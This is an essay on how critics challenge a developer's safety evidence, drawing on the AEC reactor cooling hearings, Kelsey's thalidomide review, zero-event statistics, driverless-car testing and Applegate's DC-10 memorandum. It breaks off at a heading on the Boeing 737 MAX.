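A developer can refute the claim that a test is missing by producing the test report. If it has no report, it can run the test, restrict the product until it does, or argue that the test would be pointless. The reactor industry made the last argument. Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry task force on safety research, complained that too much of the AEC's program concerned accidents that would almost certainly never occur. He said engineers could not simulate a main pipe breaking clean through in an instant "because things don't break that way."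 If he was right, the AEC was spending scarce money on accidents that would not happen. Its regulatory staff disagreed because they could not rule such accidents out.

The AEC was in a weaker position than Rockwell to call the test unnecessary, because it had asked for the experiments itself. Its outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had also urged it for years to carry them out. Critics could cite both facts without any technical knowledge of pipes.

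### An assumption that laboratory data contradicted

Publicizing a failed test had taken little expertise, but opposing the interim criteria meant disputing the AEC's technical judgment, and by then the group's one nuclear engineer had gone back to full-time teaching. Kendall, Ford and the physicist James MacKenzie carried on, new to the engineering but familiar with the physics. They reasoned that a serious flaw in any one part of the AEC's case would undermine the whole, so they did not need to match all of its expertise.

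The criteria required calculations to show that the cladding would not get hotter than 2,300°F and that no more than 1 percent of it would react with water or steam. The temperature had to stop rising while the core still had a shape that water could cool and before the cladding became too brittle. The system then had to keep removing heat for as long as the fuel produced it.

UCS attacked the assumption in the calculations that the fuel rods would keep their shape while the core was uncovered. Researchers at Oak Ridge had heated real fuel rods and found that they swelled, buckled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted peak. Swollen rods narrow the channels the water has to flow through. Industry experiments had put the swelling at no more than 60 percent, but the Oak Ridge group found it might exceed 100 percent.

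The group also found that cladding could turn brittle after 2 minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. The second result was a particular problem for the AEC, because 1,950°F is well below the limit. A rule that capped only the temperature did not limit how long the metal stayed hot. The AEC stopped funding the rod tests in June 1971, the same month it issued the criteria. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, wrote that he and his colleagues were "astounded."

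Kendall estimated from the Oak Ridge data that about 85 percent of the fuel rods were "candidates" for blocking between 70 and 100 percent of a cooling channel. He asked the Oak Ridge staff to check this calculation on his visit in November 1971, and they found it sound.

Other critics could easily copy this step. If Kendall had misread the data, he would have found out in a private meeting rather than on a witness stand. Once the laboratory had agreed with him, the AEC could not dismiss the estimate as an amateur's mistake without contradicting its own scientists. The Oak Ridge staff also shared many of the group's misgivings and gave the visitors a large number of useful documents.

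The laboratory approved only the way Kendall had used the data, and a channel identified as a candidate for blockage may not actually be blocked. A developer can answer an objection like this with better measurements, or by showing that enough water gets past the swollen rods. The developer can also drop the false assumption, include the swelling in the calculation and see whether the design still passes.

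### A margin smaller than the uncertainty

Ford raised the cooling problem in November 1971 at a licensing hearing for Indian Point 2, a reactor on the Hudson River north of New York City. The next month, the hearing board told the AEC that it had serious questions about the criteria. Other boards might raise similar questions, so the AEC called a national hearing to settle the matter for every plant. It began in January 1972 before a board of AEC employees. The participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen utilities, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. Intervenors are outsiders whom an agency admits as parties, with the right to give evidence and question witnesses. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) describes UCS as the coalition's technical arm.

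The AEC ruled that the hearing would not consider what might break a pipe or how likely a break was. The intervenors objected strongly, but the ruling also prevented the AEC from defending the criteria with its easiest reply, that the accident would almost certainly never happen. Everyone had to assume that the pipe had broken and discuss whether the emergency system would work.

Early in the hearings, the intervenors' lawyer, Myron Cherry, asked whether any member of the AEC's task force could not personally support the official testimony. Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that if one variable in the computer programs were as little as 20 percent lower, systems that satisfied the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses testified that an error of that size was within measurement uncertainty.

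Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program predicts a peak cladding temperature of 2,200°F, 100 degrees below the limit of 2,300°F. An engineer lowers one input by 20 percent, and the program predicts 2,500°F. If the available instruments can't distinguish the two input values, the original pass means very little. Anyone who has the program can repeat the exercise, and the developer's side supplies both the size of the change and the measurement error.

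Hanauer answered that the criteria were cautious enough overall, rather than proposing the more obvious remedies of measuring the variable more precisely or running the reactor at lower power. He had grounds for this, since the calculations assumed the worst possible pipe break, no useful water while the reactor emptied, and every fuel rod as hot as the others. One unfavorable variable matters less if several others are already set cautiously. But the cautious assumptions had to outweigh the possible errors, which was hard to establish without the large tests that the AEC had postponed.

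Cherry then asked Hanauer whether he or Lauben understood that part of the problem better. "I think Mr. Lauben does," Hanauer said.

### Disagreement among the AEC's own experts

The intervenors could not subpoena documents or witnesses. When Cherry threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, the AEC released most of the internal memoranda he wanted, and he received other papers in unmarked envelopes. In one memo, written four weeks before the AEC issued the criteria, two of its own specialists, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, objected to the whole approach. They believed nobody could yet predict the performance of the cooling systems well enough to license reactors based on those predictions. Colmar told the hearing that the criteria were "a triumph of hope over reason."

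P. L. Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist whose rod tests the AEC had stopped, testified that a great many of his colleagues shared his concerns. When asked to support this, he read a list of 28 names into the record, including Cottrell's. The intervenors also had a letter in which Cottrell told the AEC that his group was "not certain" the criteria gave reasonable assurance. One of Cottrell's superiors had tried to get the letter back by calling it a draft, but Cottrell testified that it was not a draft.

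Opponents can check this kind of objection when it names people and cites dated letters, because they can call those people and ask, which they can't do with a claim like "many experts are worried." Rittenhouse's list still had a weakness, because it didn't show how many of his colleagues had no such worries.

The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) answered that specialists always differ. In its *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973), the staff described the disagreement as "shadings of technical opinion" and defended the openness of the hearing. It had called twelve witnesses from Oak Ridge and the Idaho contractor, some of whom disagreed with it, and had released tens of thousands of pages, including notes of its conversations with consultants. The intervenors had also been given more than 50 of the first 122 hearing days to question other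 parties' witnesses. That was a lot of access, but the staff presented the release of internal papers as the AEC's own choice and left out Cherry's threat to sue.

Both sides also claimed that most experts agreed with them. Rosen thought the AEC was disregarding probably a majority of the knowledgeable people available to its regulatory staff. Judge Robinson (1975), in *Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found that the vast majority of witnesses considered the interim criteria adequate for the time being. Rosen meant the specialists he knew, while the witnesses included many from the companies and the agency whose reactors and rules were in question. Neither count is much use to someone who can't see how the experts were chosen.

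An official consensus is harder still to check. Shortly before the hearing, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the AEC's chairman, in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), that the public should receive its advice only as written reports representing a consensus. In later sworn written answers to the intervenors' questions, the committee said that some parts of the cooling analysis had not been proved cautious, but that reactors could run without undue risk if the AEC applied the criteria properly. Under questioning, Hanauer admitted that three of the committee's members who knew most about emergency cooling had expressed concerns, which readers could not have learned from the committee's reports.

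### Shaw and Kendall on the witness stand

Ford's lack of qualifications was a problem for the intervenors. Industry lawyers argued that he was not competent to question technical witnesses, and a member of the hearing board called him an "instant expert." He admitted that he had no training in physics but said he had learned enough from his colleagues to "ask the right questions." The board let him stay provisionally.

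In April 1972 he questioned Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development and its safety research. Shaw said that the criteria were adequate and that no important experimental data were missing. He also said he had written his testimony entirely by himself.

Ford asked Shaw whether the criteria's formula for how heat passes from the rods to the coolant described steady conditions or rapidly changing ones, as in an accident. Shaw could not recall having looked at the question in those terms, or whether he had read the report that the AEC cited for the formula. He could not name any document that he had consulted. When Ford asked which experiments provided the basic data on refilling a hot core, Shaw called that a detail. The data came from a program that Shaw believed he had started himself. *Nucleonics Week*, a trade newsletter, reported that the intervenors had "verbally floored" him.

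None of this proved the criteria wrong. An administrator with more than twenty years in the business can't be expected to remember every formula, as Shaw told Ford. Shaw's mistake was to claim judgments as his alone when he could not name their sources. If he had said that his engineers relied on certain reports and that he trusted them, Ford would have had to challenge the reports.

Kendall's turn came in August, when he and Ford had to defend 300 pages of written testimony. The industry's side expected a rout, and an AEC staff member invited a *New York Times* reporter to watch. Primack and von Hippel report in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* that Kendall withstood nearly two weeks of cross-examination without a serious setback, though he lost fifteen pounds. He used some of the questions to argue that reactors might be even less safe than he had written.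 Barton Cowan, the lawyer for the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, was soon disputing the accuracy of quotations. He announced he would discredit Kendall with questions from 24 technical disciplines, but he never got beyond the first two, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics.

Cowan also asked, sarcastically, whether the AEC's staff might be better placed than UCS to judge reactor safety. It was a fair question, and Ford answered that the staff had relied on the manufacturers' analyses and had ignored, or never seen, independent ones from the AEC's own laboratories that reached different conclusions. Cowan then asked whether anybody knew more than the two of them about any area of emergency cooling.

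Ford replied that on general knowledge of the field they would "readily defer" to the engineers who had dedicated themselves to it. Kendall agreed that many of the witnesses knew far more facts than he did. The trouble with the Oak Ridge scientists, he said, was "not that they do not know enough, it is that they are not heard." Unlike the laboratory's employees, he and Ford could speak freely.

They could make the concession because their argument depended on what the AEC's researchers had measured and written down, which was now in the hearing record, and not on knowing more than the AEC. A critic whose case rests on personal judgment can't admit that the other side has better judgment without ending the argument.

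The method also required standing and money. Kendall was a full professor who had advised the Defense Department, which must have made him harder to dismiss than most intervenors. He and Ford had spent about $200,000 by the time Primack and von Hippel wrote, and had raised a good part of it themselves. In *Henry Kendall*, an oral history interview with Aaserud (1986), Kendall said that by early 1972 the reactor campaign was just the two of them working under the organization's name. Even a sympathetic outsider like Ralph Nader wanted to check the case before joining. Kendall recalled that it took six months of briefings to satisfy him that the objection was technically sound.

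### What the AEC changed

In December 1973 the AEC's commissioners issued a final rule that largely followed their regulatory staff's proposals. It lowered the temperature limit from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. It also limited how far the cladding could oxidize, because metal can turn brittle at a lower temperature if it stays hot for long enough. Manufacturers now had to calculate how fuel rods would swell and rupture, and how this would affect the flow of water.

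These changes closely match the Oak Ridge evidence, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) staff cited embrittlement experiments in the hearing record as the basis for the new limits. The hearing may not have been the only reason for the changes, because the staff pointed out that the 1971 criteria were written with the expectation that they would be revised once better data arrived. But the hearing forced the AEC to consider, in public, results from experiments it had stopped funding.

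Kendall and Ford had argued that without better experiments the AEC had no basis for licensing any water-cooled reactors. The commissioners did not accept that, and Kendall had already called the staff's changes largely "cosmetic." The manufacturers did not get their way either. Three of the four had wanted weaker criteria, and General Electric had wanted the criteria made no stricter. The staff thought some plants might have to cut their power by as much as 20 percent until they improved their cooling systems, although others doubted that any would have to. Walker and Wellock describe the revisions as "small but important."

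In autumn 1972, halfway through the hearing, the AEC instructed its local licensing boards to disregard emergency cooling and proceed with seventeen new plants, saying that the country needed them and they were safe enough. That settled much of the practical question before the hearing ended. The intervenors felt betrayed, because they had agreed to a national hearing in place of separate fights over each reactor. Kendall concluded that the AEC had used the hearing to keep the issue away from the local boards while the plants came into service, and the instruction had that effect whether or not the AEC intended it.

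The courts ruled against the critics. ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1974), a summary in a law reporter, records that a federal appeals court upheld the license of the Pilgrim plant, where UCS had begun. In 1975 the same court refused a request from Nader and the environmental group Friends of the Earth to shut down twenty reactors or reduce their power. It held that the law required "reasonable assurance" of safety, not certainty. Robinson added a practical argument that critics should take seriously. If an agency had to close reactors whenever witnesses at a hearing on stricter rules criticized the existing ones, it could never consider stricter rules without putting every plant at risk of closure.

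The AEC had also told the petitioners that none of the experts they relied on supported the relief they wanted. This was a gap in the critics' case. Lauben and Cottrell had doubted the criteria but had not asked for a shutdown. Colmar had gone further and called some reduction in power desirable. Critics who quote an opponent's experts can cite their authority for the objection, but not for a remedy the experts never requested.

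The biggest change was inside the agency. In May 1973 a new AEC chairman, the marine biologist Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on conventional reactors away from Shaw's office and put it under a former chairman of the advisory committee. A few weeks later Shaw resigned at her demand. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee, Oak Ridge's home state, had proposed much the same reorganization a year earlier and failed. Primack and von Hippel attribute the success of the 1973 reorganization partly to the change of leadership and partly to pressure from the intervenors and their allies.

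Walker concludes that the outstanding cooling problems eventually proved resolvable, given time, money and effort. He thinks the critics' emphasis on the failures obscured the faults of the semiscale model, the good results of other experiments and the improvements manufacturers had made since 1966. He also faults the AEC for hiding the bad results and then rushing out criteria to calm the public before its own task force had finished. His verdict is reasonably consistent with Kendall and Ford's eventual argument that in 1971 nobody knew whether the systems would work, but it is hard to reconcile with their first report's claim that the systems would probably fail. In 1986, Kendall believed that events had proved him right about nuclear power. He pointed to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the industry's poor finances and the change in public opinion, but none of these settles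 whether the emergency water would have reached the core after a pipe break.

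## Arguing from missing evidence

By the end of the cooling hearings, Kendall and Ford were arguing that nobody knew whether the emergency systems would work. A critic who argues this way has to show that the developer's evidence would have looked much the same if the product were dangerous, but doesn't have to prove that it is. Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used this kind of argument in 1960 and 1961 to keep the sedative thalidomide off the American market.

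### The thalidomide application

A 1938 law required companies to file an application showing that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug, even if the reviewer had forgotten the deadline. A reviewer could stop the 60-day count by telling the company that its application was incomplete and listing what was missing. A revised application started another 60 days.

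Kelsey joined the FDA in August 1960 and received the thalidomide file about a month later. In an oral history for the agency, she recalled that her supervisors gave it to her, their newest reviewer, because they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill. The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati had applied to sell the drug under license from the German firm Chemie Grünenthal. Kelsey reviewed the evidence from patients, Lee Geismar the chemistry, and Jiro Oyama the animal studies. The historian Cheryl Warsh (2018) notes that later accounts of a woman alone against a corporation often leave out Geismar and Oyama.

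All three reviewers found gaps. Large doses had not harmed animals, but the animals absorbed the drug poorly, so perhaps too little had reached their blood to cause harm. According to Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster*, Kelsey also noticed that thalidomide did not put animals to sleep. Animals that did not show the drug's main effect might not show its harmful effects either. As evidence from patients, Merrell had sent about thirty doctors' reports, most of which Kelsey considered closer to testimonials than to studies. While working at a medical journal in the early 1950s, she had kept an informal list of doctors who repeatedly submitted poor papers, and at the FDA she found many of the same names in drug applications.

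On November 10, 1960, just as the 60 days ran out, she wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete. Joseph Murray, the company's contact with the agency, telephoned, visited with new data and telephoned again. In January he asked her superiors for a different reviewer, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. He was under pressure because Merrell had sales staff waiting and wanted the drug in shops for Christmas, when sedatives sold best.

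### The question about pregnancy

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor. Four of his patients, who had taken thalidomide nightly for more than a year, had developed numbness and prickling in their feet and hands, signs of peripheral neuritis, or nerve damage. Murray telephoned on February 23 and did not mention the letter until Kelsey asked, although he had written to the drug's British distributor about it a week earlier. The distributor had heard from Florence two years before and had put a warning on its labels in August 1960, the month before Merrell applied.

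In May, Kelsey wrote to Murray that the burden of proof lay with the applicant and that he had not been forthright about the neuritis. Murray complained to her boss, Ralph Smith, that the letter was "somewhat libelous." Smith told him Kelsey had the agency's backing, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

The neuritis led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. She reasoned that if a drug could damage an adult's nerves within months, it might harm a fetus exposed for up to nine months. She had other reasons for concern. During the war she had found that rabbit embryos could not break down quinine, although adult rabbits did so easily. Doctors had also recently learned that the antibiotic chloramphenicol was especially toxic to small babies, whose livers could not process it.

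Merrell knew of no problems in pregnancy, but it had studied thalidomide only in women close to giving birth. The obstetrician Ray Nulsen published the results in June 1961. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* reports that he later admitted under oath that Merrell's director of clinical research had written the paper. Nulsen had reported his findings by telephone, or perhaps over lunch or golf.

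An honest version of that study would also have missed the limb defects. Thalidomide damages a baby's limbs when the mother takes it during a period of about two weeks, beginning roughly three weeks after fertilization. Nulsen's patients were in their last three months of pregnancy, so Merrell could have carefully followed ten thousand such women without seeing any limb defects.

Murray also argued that doctors would already have noticed any problem, because so many people abroad used the drug. That is reasonable if somebody is looking and knows what to look for. But H. Weicker, who was investigating a rise in deformed births in Germany, ruled out thalidomide because American hospitals had reported few such births and he wrongly believed the drug was on sale there. Merrell and Weicker were each reassured by a lack of reports from the other side of the Atlantic.

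In September 1961 Merrell brought its doctors to Washington to support the application. Kelsey recalled that many such visitors thought the FDA was obstructive, but they stopped criticizing it when somebody asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because they could see there were no data.

### What Kelsey did not know

Kelsey didn't know that babies in Europe had been born without arms or legs, and she was more worried about the neuritis. She was surprised when Murray telephoned on November 30, 1961, to say that the German company was withdrawing the drug. By then Merrell had agreed to print warnings about both neuritis and pregnancy, though never in a form that satisfied the agency. A more careful company might well have won approval with a warning label, and some women would probably have taken the drug in early pregnancy anyway.

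She also didn't know how many Americans were already taking thalidomide. Merrell had given her the names of thirty or forty doctors who were testing the drug, but had supplied it to 1,267. The FDA later identified 17 affected children in the United States, and linked ten of them to these supplies. Refusing to approve the drug had stopped its sale, but the law then let companies distribute unapproved drugs for testing without the agency's permission.

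Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962. The public heard nothing until July 15, when *The Washington Post* called Kelsey a heroine on its front page. The staff of Senator Estes Kefauver, who wanted stricter drug laws, had leaked the story. In August President Kennedy gave her a medal, although its winners had already been announced, and in October he signed a law that ended automatic approval.

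Kelsey's reasoning was the same in 1962 as it had been when Murray asked for another reviewer. If thalidomide had been harmless, few people would remember her letters, except perhaps as an example of red tape. Her refusal was sound because she knew in 1961 that important information was missing and that people who could not sleep had other drugs. Merrell's best argument was that those other drugs, barbiturates, were lethal in overdose and thalidomide mostly was not. Kelsey saw some truth in this, since many people who take an overdose hope someone will find them in time, but she did not think it outweighed what nobody knew about thalidomide.

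### How much a clean record proves

Even when a test can detect a harm, a clean result does not completely rule it out. In 1995, when surgeons were proudly reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* of a rule that the statistician Hanley had published in 1983.

Suppose that each use of a product independently causes a certain harm with probability *p*. After *n* uses without harm, the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n* when *n* is large, a result known as the rule of three. The chance of *n* harmless uses in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, that value is approximately 3/*n*.

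If a trial of 300 patients finds no harm, it rules out only harm rates above 3/300, or 1 percent. If a million people then took the drug, up to 10,000 could be harmed without contradicting the trial's result.

Excluding a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000 requires observing 30,000 patients with none harmed, because 3/*n* equals 1/10,000 when *n* is 30,000.

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study of driverless cars by Kalra and Paddock, which treated each mile as a trial. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive that far without killing anyone to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night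 at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

The rule depends on conditions that developers and critics both tend to forget. The trials have to be independent, but a hundred cars that run the same software share its faults. A flaw triggered by low winter sun could affect all of them in the same week, after millions of clean miles in summer. The trials must also resemble real use, and those in Merrell's study did not. Someone has to record the harm if it occurs, and data collected during golf games are not reliable enough for this. The rule also suits harms that are rare without the product. Many people have heart attacks whatever drug they take, so a study of heart attacks needs a comparison group.

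Critics can also misuse the bound by treating it as an estimate. Three hundred clean trials are compatible with any rate from zero to 1 percent. If an older drug is known to harm half a percent of patients, the bound makes the new one look twice as dangerous, although it harmed none of the 300 patients. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds makes the result increasingly pessimistic. Adding the 1 percent bounds for ten side effects gives 10 percent, but if none of the 300 patients had any of the ten, the bound on having at least one is still 1 percent.

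*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* favors being "candid" over "conservative" and recommends including whatever else is known, such as how similar products have behaved. Developers can fairly ask for this. Merrell could have cited the good record of other sedatives, though Kelsey could then have cited quinine and chloramphenicol.

### Graham's 95 percent

Four decades after thalidomide, FDA scientist David Graham complained that his own agency had reversed Kelsey's burden of proof. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (Graham, 2004), which he gave to a Senate committee seven weeks after the manufacturer of the painkiller Vioxx withdrew it, he accepted that the FDA should approve a drug only when trials show with 95 percent certainty that it works. But he said the agency applied the same standard to harm, treating a drug as safe until somebody proved otherwise.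 He said this proof often required extremely large studies, and "those large studies can't be done."

He said that most people carry an umbrella when the forecast gives an 80 percent chance of rain, but an official using the FDA's standard would wait for 95 percent. He also said that if someone loaded 90 bullets into a pistol with 100 chambers, the agency would conclude that the gun was not loaded.

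Graham was right about the size of studies. If 1 percent of patients on an old drug have a heart attack within a year and a new drug raises this to 1.5 percent, a trial that gives each drug to 1,000 people will have, on average, 10 heart attacks in one group and 15 in the other. Chance can easily hide that gap. A standard test for extra harm, at the 5 percent level, would detect the difference only about 26 percent of the time, a figure statisticians call the test's power. To raise the power to 80 percent, a common target, the trial would need about 6,100 people in each group. A regulator who takes the smaller trial's lack of a significant result as evidence of safety will pass most drugs like this one.

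However, his comparisons misinterpret the 95 percent. The p-value is the probability that a harmless drug would produce figures at least as bad as those observed, and a result is significant at the 5 percent level if its p-value is 5 percent or less. The p-value is not the probability that the drug is harmless, so subtracting it from 100 percent does not give the probability that the drug is harmful. A p-value of 0.20 is therefore not comparable to a forecast of an 80 percent chance of rain.

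Suppose 1,000 new drugs go through the small trial, and 100 of them raise heart attacks as described. The test flags 26 of the harmful drugs and, by chance, 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Only 26 of the 71 flagged drugs, or 37 percent, are harmful, although each result met the standard that Graham called 95 percent certainty. Of the 929 drugs that passed, 74 are harmful, or 8 percent, which is only slightly lower than the 10 percent among all 1,000 drugs.

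The FDA also had a reason for a strict threshold that Graham did not discuss. Trials record many side effects, and if officials check twenty unrelated ones at the 5 percent level, a harmless drug has a 64 percent chance of failing on at least one. With a looser standard, labels would fill up with false warnings, and doctors might stop reading them.

Graham could have kept the useful part of his umbrella comparison, which is that people sensibly take easy precautions against serious harm even when its probability is well below 95 percent. A critic making that case should report the trial's power and what earlier studies found, then estimate how likely the harm is. If several earlier studies also found signs of harm, the estimate can be high even when the latest result is not statistically significant.

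### When a demand for proof amounts to a ban

No finite number of clean trials brings the upper bound on the rate of harm down to zero, so no study can give a critic proof that a product never causes harm. A demand for proof of a very low rate can also be impossible to meet before release. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test fleets could not possibly drive hundreds of millions of miles before the cars went on sale. Only cars in general use could cover that distance, so a critic who insists on 275 million clean miles before release is ruling out the only practical way to get them.

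Most good cars would also fail to meet the demand. Cars that killed people at half the human rate would be expected to cause 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only a 22 percent chance of causing none. Proving that the cars are better than human drivers would be harder still. To show a 20 percent improvement in the death rate with 80 percent statistical power, a hundred cars would have to drive a total of 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

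That doesn't justify selling the cars untested. Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to remain even after simulations and other methods had supplemented road testing. They recommended pilot studies, with shared liability and rules that officials would revise as the evidence came in. For some products a pilot could be disastrous, and a critic may reasonably conclude that nobody should deploy a product whose safety can't be tested. The critic is then asking for the product to be refused, and has to defend that by weighing the expected harm against what people would lose without it. A critic who calls this a request for more evidence avoids that comparison and leaves the developer looking for a study that doesn't exist.

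### Naming a study that would settle the matter

A critic making a fair request for evidence specifies the harm, the highest rate of it they would accept, the number of trials needed to rule out a higher rate, and how long those trials would take. They also state which result would lead them to drop their objection.

As Kelsey remembered it, the FDA told Merrell that it wanted some case histories of women who had taken thalidomide throughout pregnancy. Collecting them would not have required an experiment, because doctors in Europe were already prescribing the drug to pregnant women. Phocomelia, the limb defect thalidomide causes, normally affects fewer than one baby in 100,000, so even one or two cases would have stood out. If the drug had deformed, say, one in five babies whose mothers took it in the critical weeks, 14 such pregnancies would have had a better than 95 percent chance of including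 at least one case.

Records of thalidomide use in pregnancy would have needed to start from prescriptions, because mothers often left the drug out of their own reports. In the German investigation, about 20 percent of mothers of deformed babies reported thalidomide on the first questionnaires, and half did when the pediatrician Widukind Lenz asked about it by name, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Kelsey also did not specify how many pregnancies the records should cover. If she had asked for 300 pregnancies in which the mother took the drug during the first three months, Merrell would have known when it had met her request, and finding no cases of phocomelia would have ruled out rates above 1 percent.

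A critic of driverless cars could ask for evidence on injuries, which are far more common than deaths. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would meet the 95 percent standard, and a hundred cars could drive that in two months. But demanding a perfect record is unfair for the same reason as with deaths, and two of the Google fleet's crashes had already involved injuries. A better test would allow up to 12 injuries in 26 million miles, about 14 months of driving for a hundred cars. Cars no safer than human drivers would pass at most 4 percent of the time, and cars twice as safe would pass about 79 percent of the time.

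A test of self-driving cars can use injuries as a proxy for deaths only if the cars injure and kill people in roughly the same proportion as human drivers do. A critic who suspects that the cars will have fewer minor crashes but more fatal ones should say so before the test begins, because a developer who hears it only after the cars pass will take it for an excuse.

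## Dissenting from inside, or resigning

The intervenors in the reactor cooling hearings had to threaten a lawsuit before they could read memoranda by the AEC's engineers. A critic who works for the developer or its regulator can often read such memoranda freely, and can ask whoever ran a failed test what went wrong. Managers also can't easily call someone a kook after hiring them for their expertise.

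Contracts and secrecy rules may stop insiders from showing outsiders the evidence, so they may have to ask the public to take their word for it. Their employer controls their salary and staff, as Tamplin found at Livermore. They can also acquire a record of going along with decisions they later oppose. An engineer who condemns a design after approving it for ten years will have to explain why they approved it, and a written objection from the time is about the only good defense.

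Many insiders fear losing their influence most of all. *The Advisor's Dilemma*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent*, describes government science advisers who consider going public but expect to lose access and worry that a "yes man" will replace them. The chapter concedes that this concern is legitimate but argues that advisers give it too much weight. People in politics often achieve about a tenth of what they had hoped. An adviser in a difficult dispute has already learned this about the present issue but still expects more from future ones, and so keeps saving influence for later.

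The chapter also considers the argument that advisers owe officials the confidentiality that lawyers owe clients, and responds that the government is not the public's opponent in a lawsuit. That response is weaker for a company engineer, whose employer is a private client, but engineers' professional codes put public safety ahead of the employer's interests.

### The order of steps

Insiders who object usually have five steps open to them, and it generally makes sense to take them in this order:

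1. A written objection to someone who can fix the problem. It is cheap, it puts a date on the warning, and the recipient may know a good answer.
2. A formal dissent procedure, if there is one. Somebody other than the critic's manager then has to consider the objection.
3. A regulator or legislature. The critic will probably lose the employer's trust, but these bodies can demand documents.
4. Resignation. It demonstrates sincerity, but the critic can no longer see new evidence or vote on the next decision.
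5. Publicity. Once a story is in the newspapers, the critic has little control over it.

Lochbaum and Prevatte followed roughly this order when they raised concerns about the Susquehanna fuel pool. Critics have good reason to skip steps when people are in immediate danger, or when the manager they are complaining about runs the complaints procedure. They can also go public without resigning. A critic should decide in advance how long to wait for an answer, because an employer can respond politely and still delay for a long time.

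### Applegate's memorandum

On June 12, 1972, a rear cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the pressure in the cabin above pushed down part of the floor, which carried the cables that controlled the tail. The pilots managed to land, and everyone survived.

Dan Applegate was director of product engineering at Convair, the subcontractor responsible for the doors. On June 27 he wrote to J. B. Hurt, Convair's DC-10 program manager. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), he warned that the door had become progressively less safe during the program. In a 1970 ground test, a door had blown off and caused damage that would have left the pilots unable to control the tail in flight. Applegate called the fixes that the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, proposed after Windsor "Bandaid" repairs. He expected doors to come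 open and aircraft to crash as a result during the airplane's twenty-odd years of service. He also argued that the floor needed vents to equalize the pressure even if the door were perfect, because a bomb or a collision could also empty the hold of air.

His objection was easy to check because he described a test result, a mechanism and a remedy. He opened with Convair's potential legal liability to appeal to his employer's interests, but liability also gave his managers a reason to keep quiet. According to Fielder's *DC-10 Case*, the contract's "reliance clause" required Convair to raise disagreements about the design philosophy at the design stage or pay for later changes. Airplanes were already coming off the production line, so a warning might have left Convair paying to modify them. Design News reports that management also assumed McDonnell Douglas already knew about the problems. Convair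 never raised the matter with McDonnell Douglas.

Much the same objections had already reached the government. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, issued its *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972) on July 6. It asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a door that could not appear locked unless its pins were engaged, and for a way to protect the floor from a sudden loss of pressure. According to the FAA's account of the accident, the agency had written a directive on the door that would have been legally binding, but did not release it. Instead, the FAA's head had agreed with McDonnell Douglas that the company would send airlines service bulletins, which they could legally ignore. Fielder explains that a public directive would have helped Lockheed, whose airliner competed with the DC-10.

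On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door shortly after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died. Factory records showed that workers had made every change in the bulletins, but they had not fitted a metal plate that would have prevented handlers from forcing the lock. On March 6, the FAA finally made the 1972 changes compulsory (NTSB, 1974). It later required a redesigned door and vents in the floor.

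Applegate was clearly right about the floor. It is less certain that he was right to call the door repairs inadequate. French investigators also thought they were, but McDonnell Douglas could say that its fix might have saved this airplane if workers had installed it.

Applegate's warning had been specific, and the NTSB had independently agreed with it, but nobody who could ground the DC-10 had to answer either of them. In 1974 Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* reported the NTSB's estimate that only about half of its recommended design changes became directives. Since 1975 federal law has required the Secretary of Transportation to reply to each NTSB recommendation within 90 days and explain any refusal.

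Applegate did not take his memorandum outside Convair, and it became public only in the lawsuits after the crash. If he had gone to the FAA, it might have ignored him, as it ignored the NTSB. But the agency's agreement with McDonnell Douglas was meant to avoid publicity, which suggests that the company feared publicity most.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

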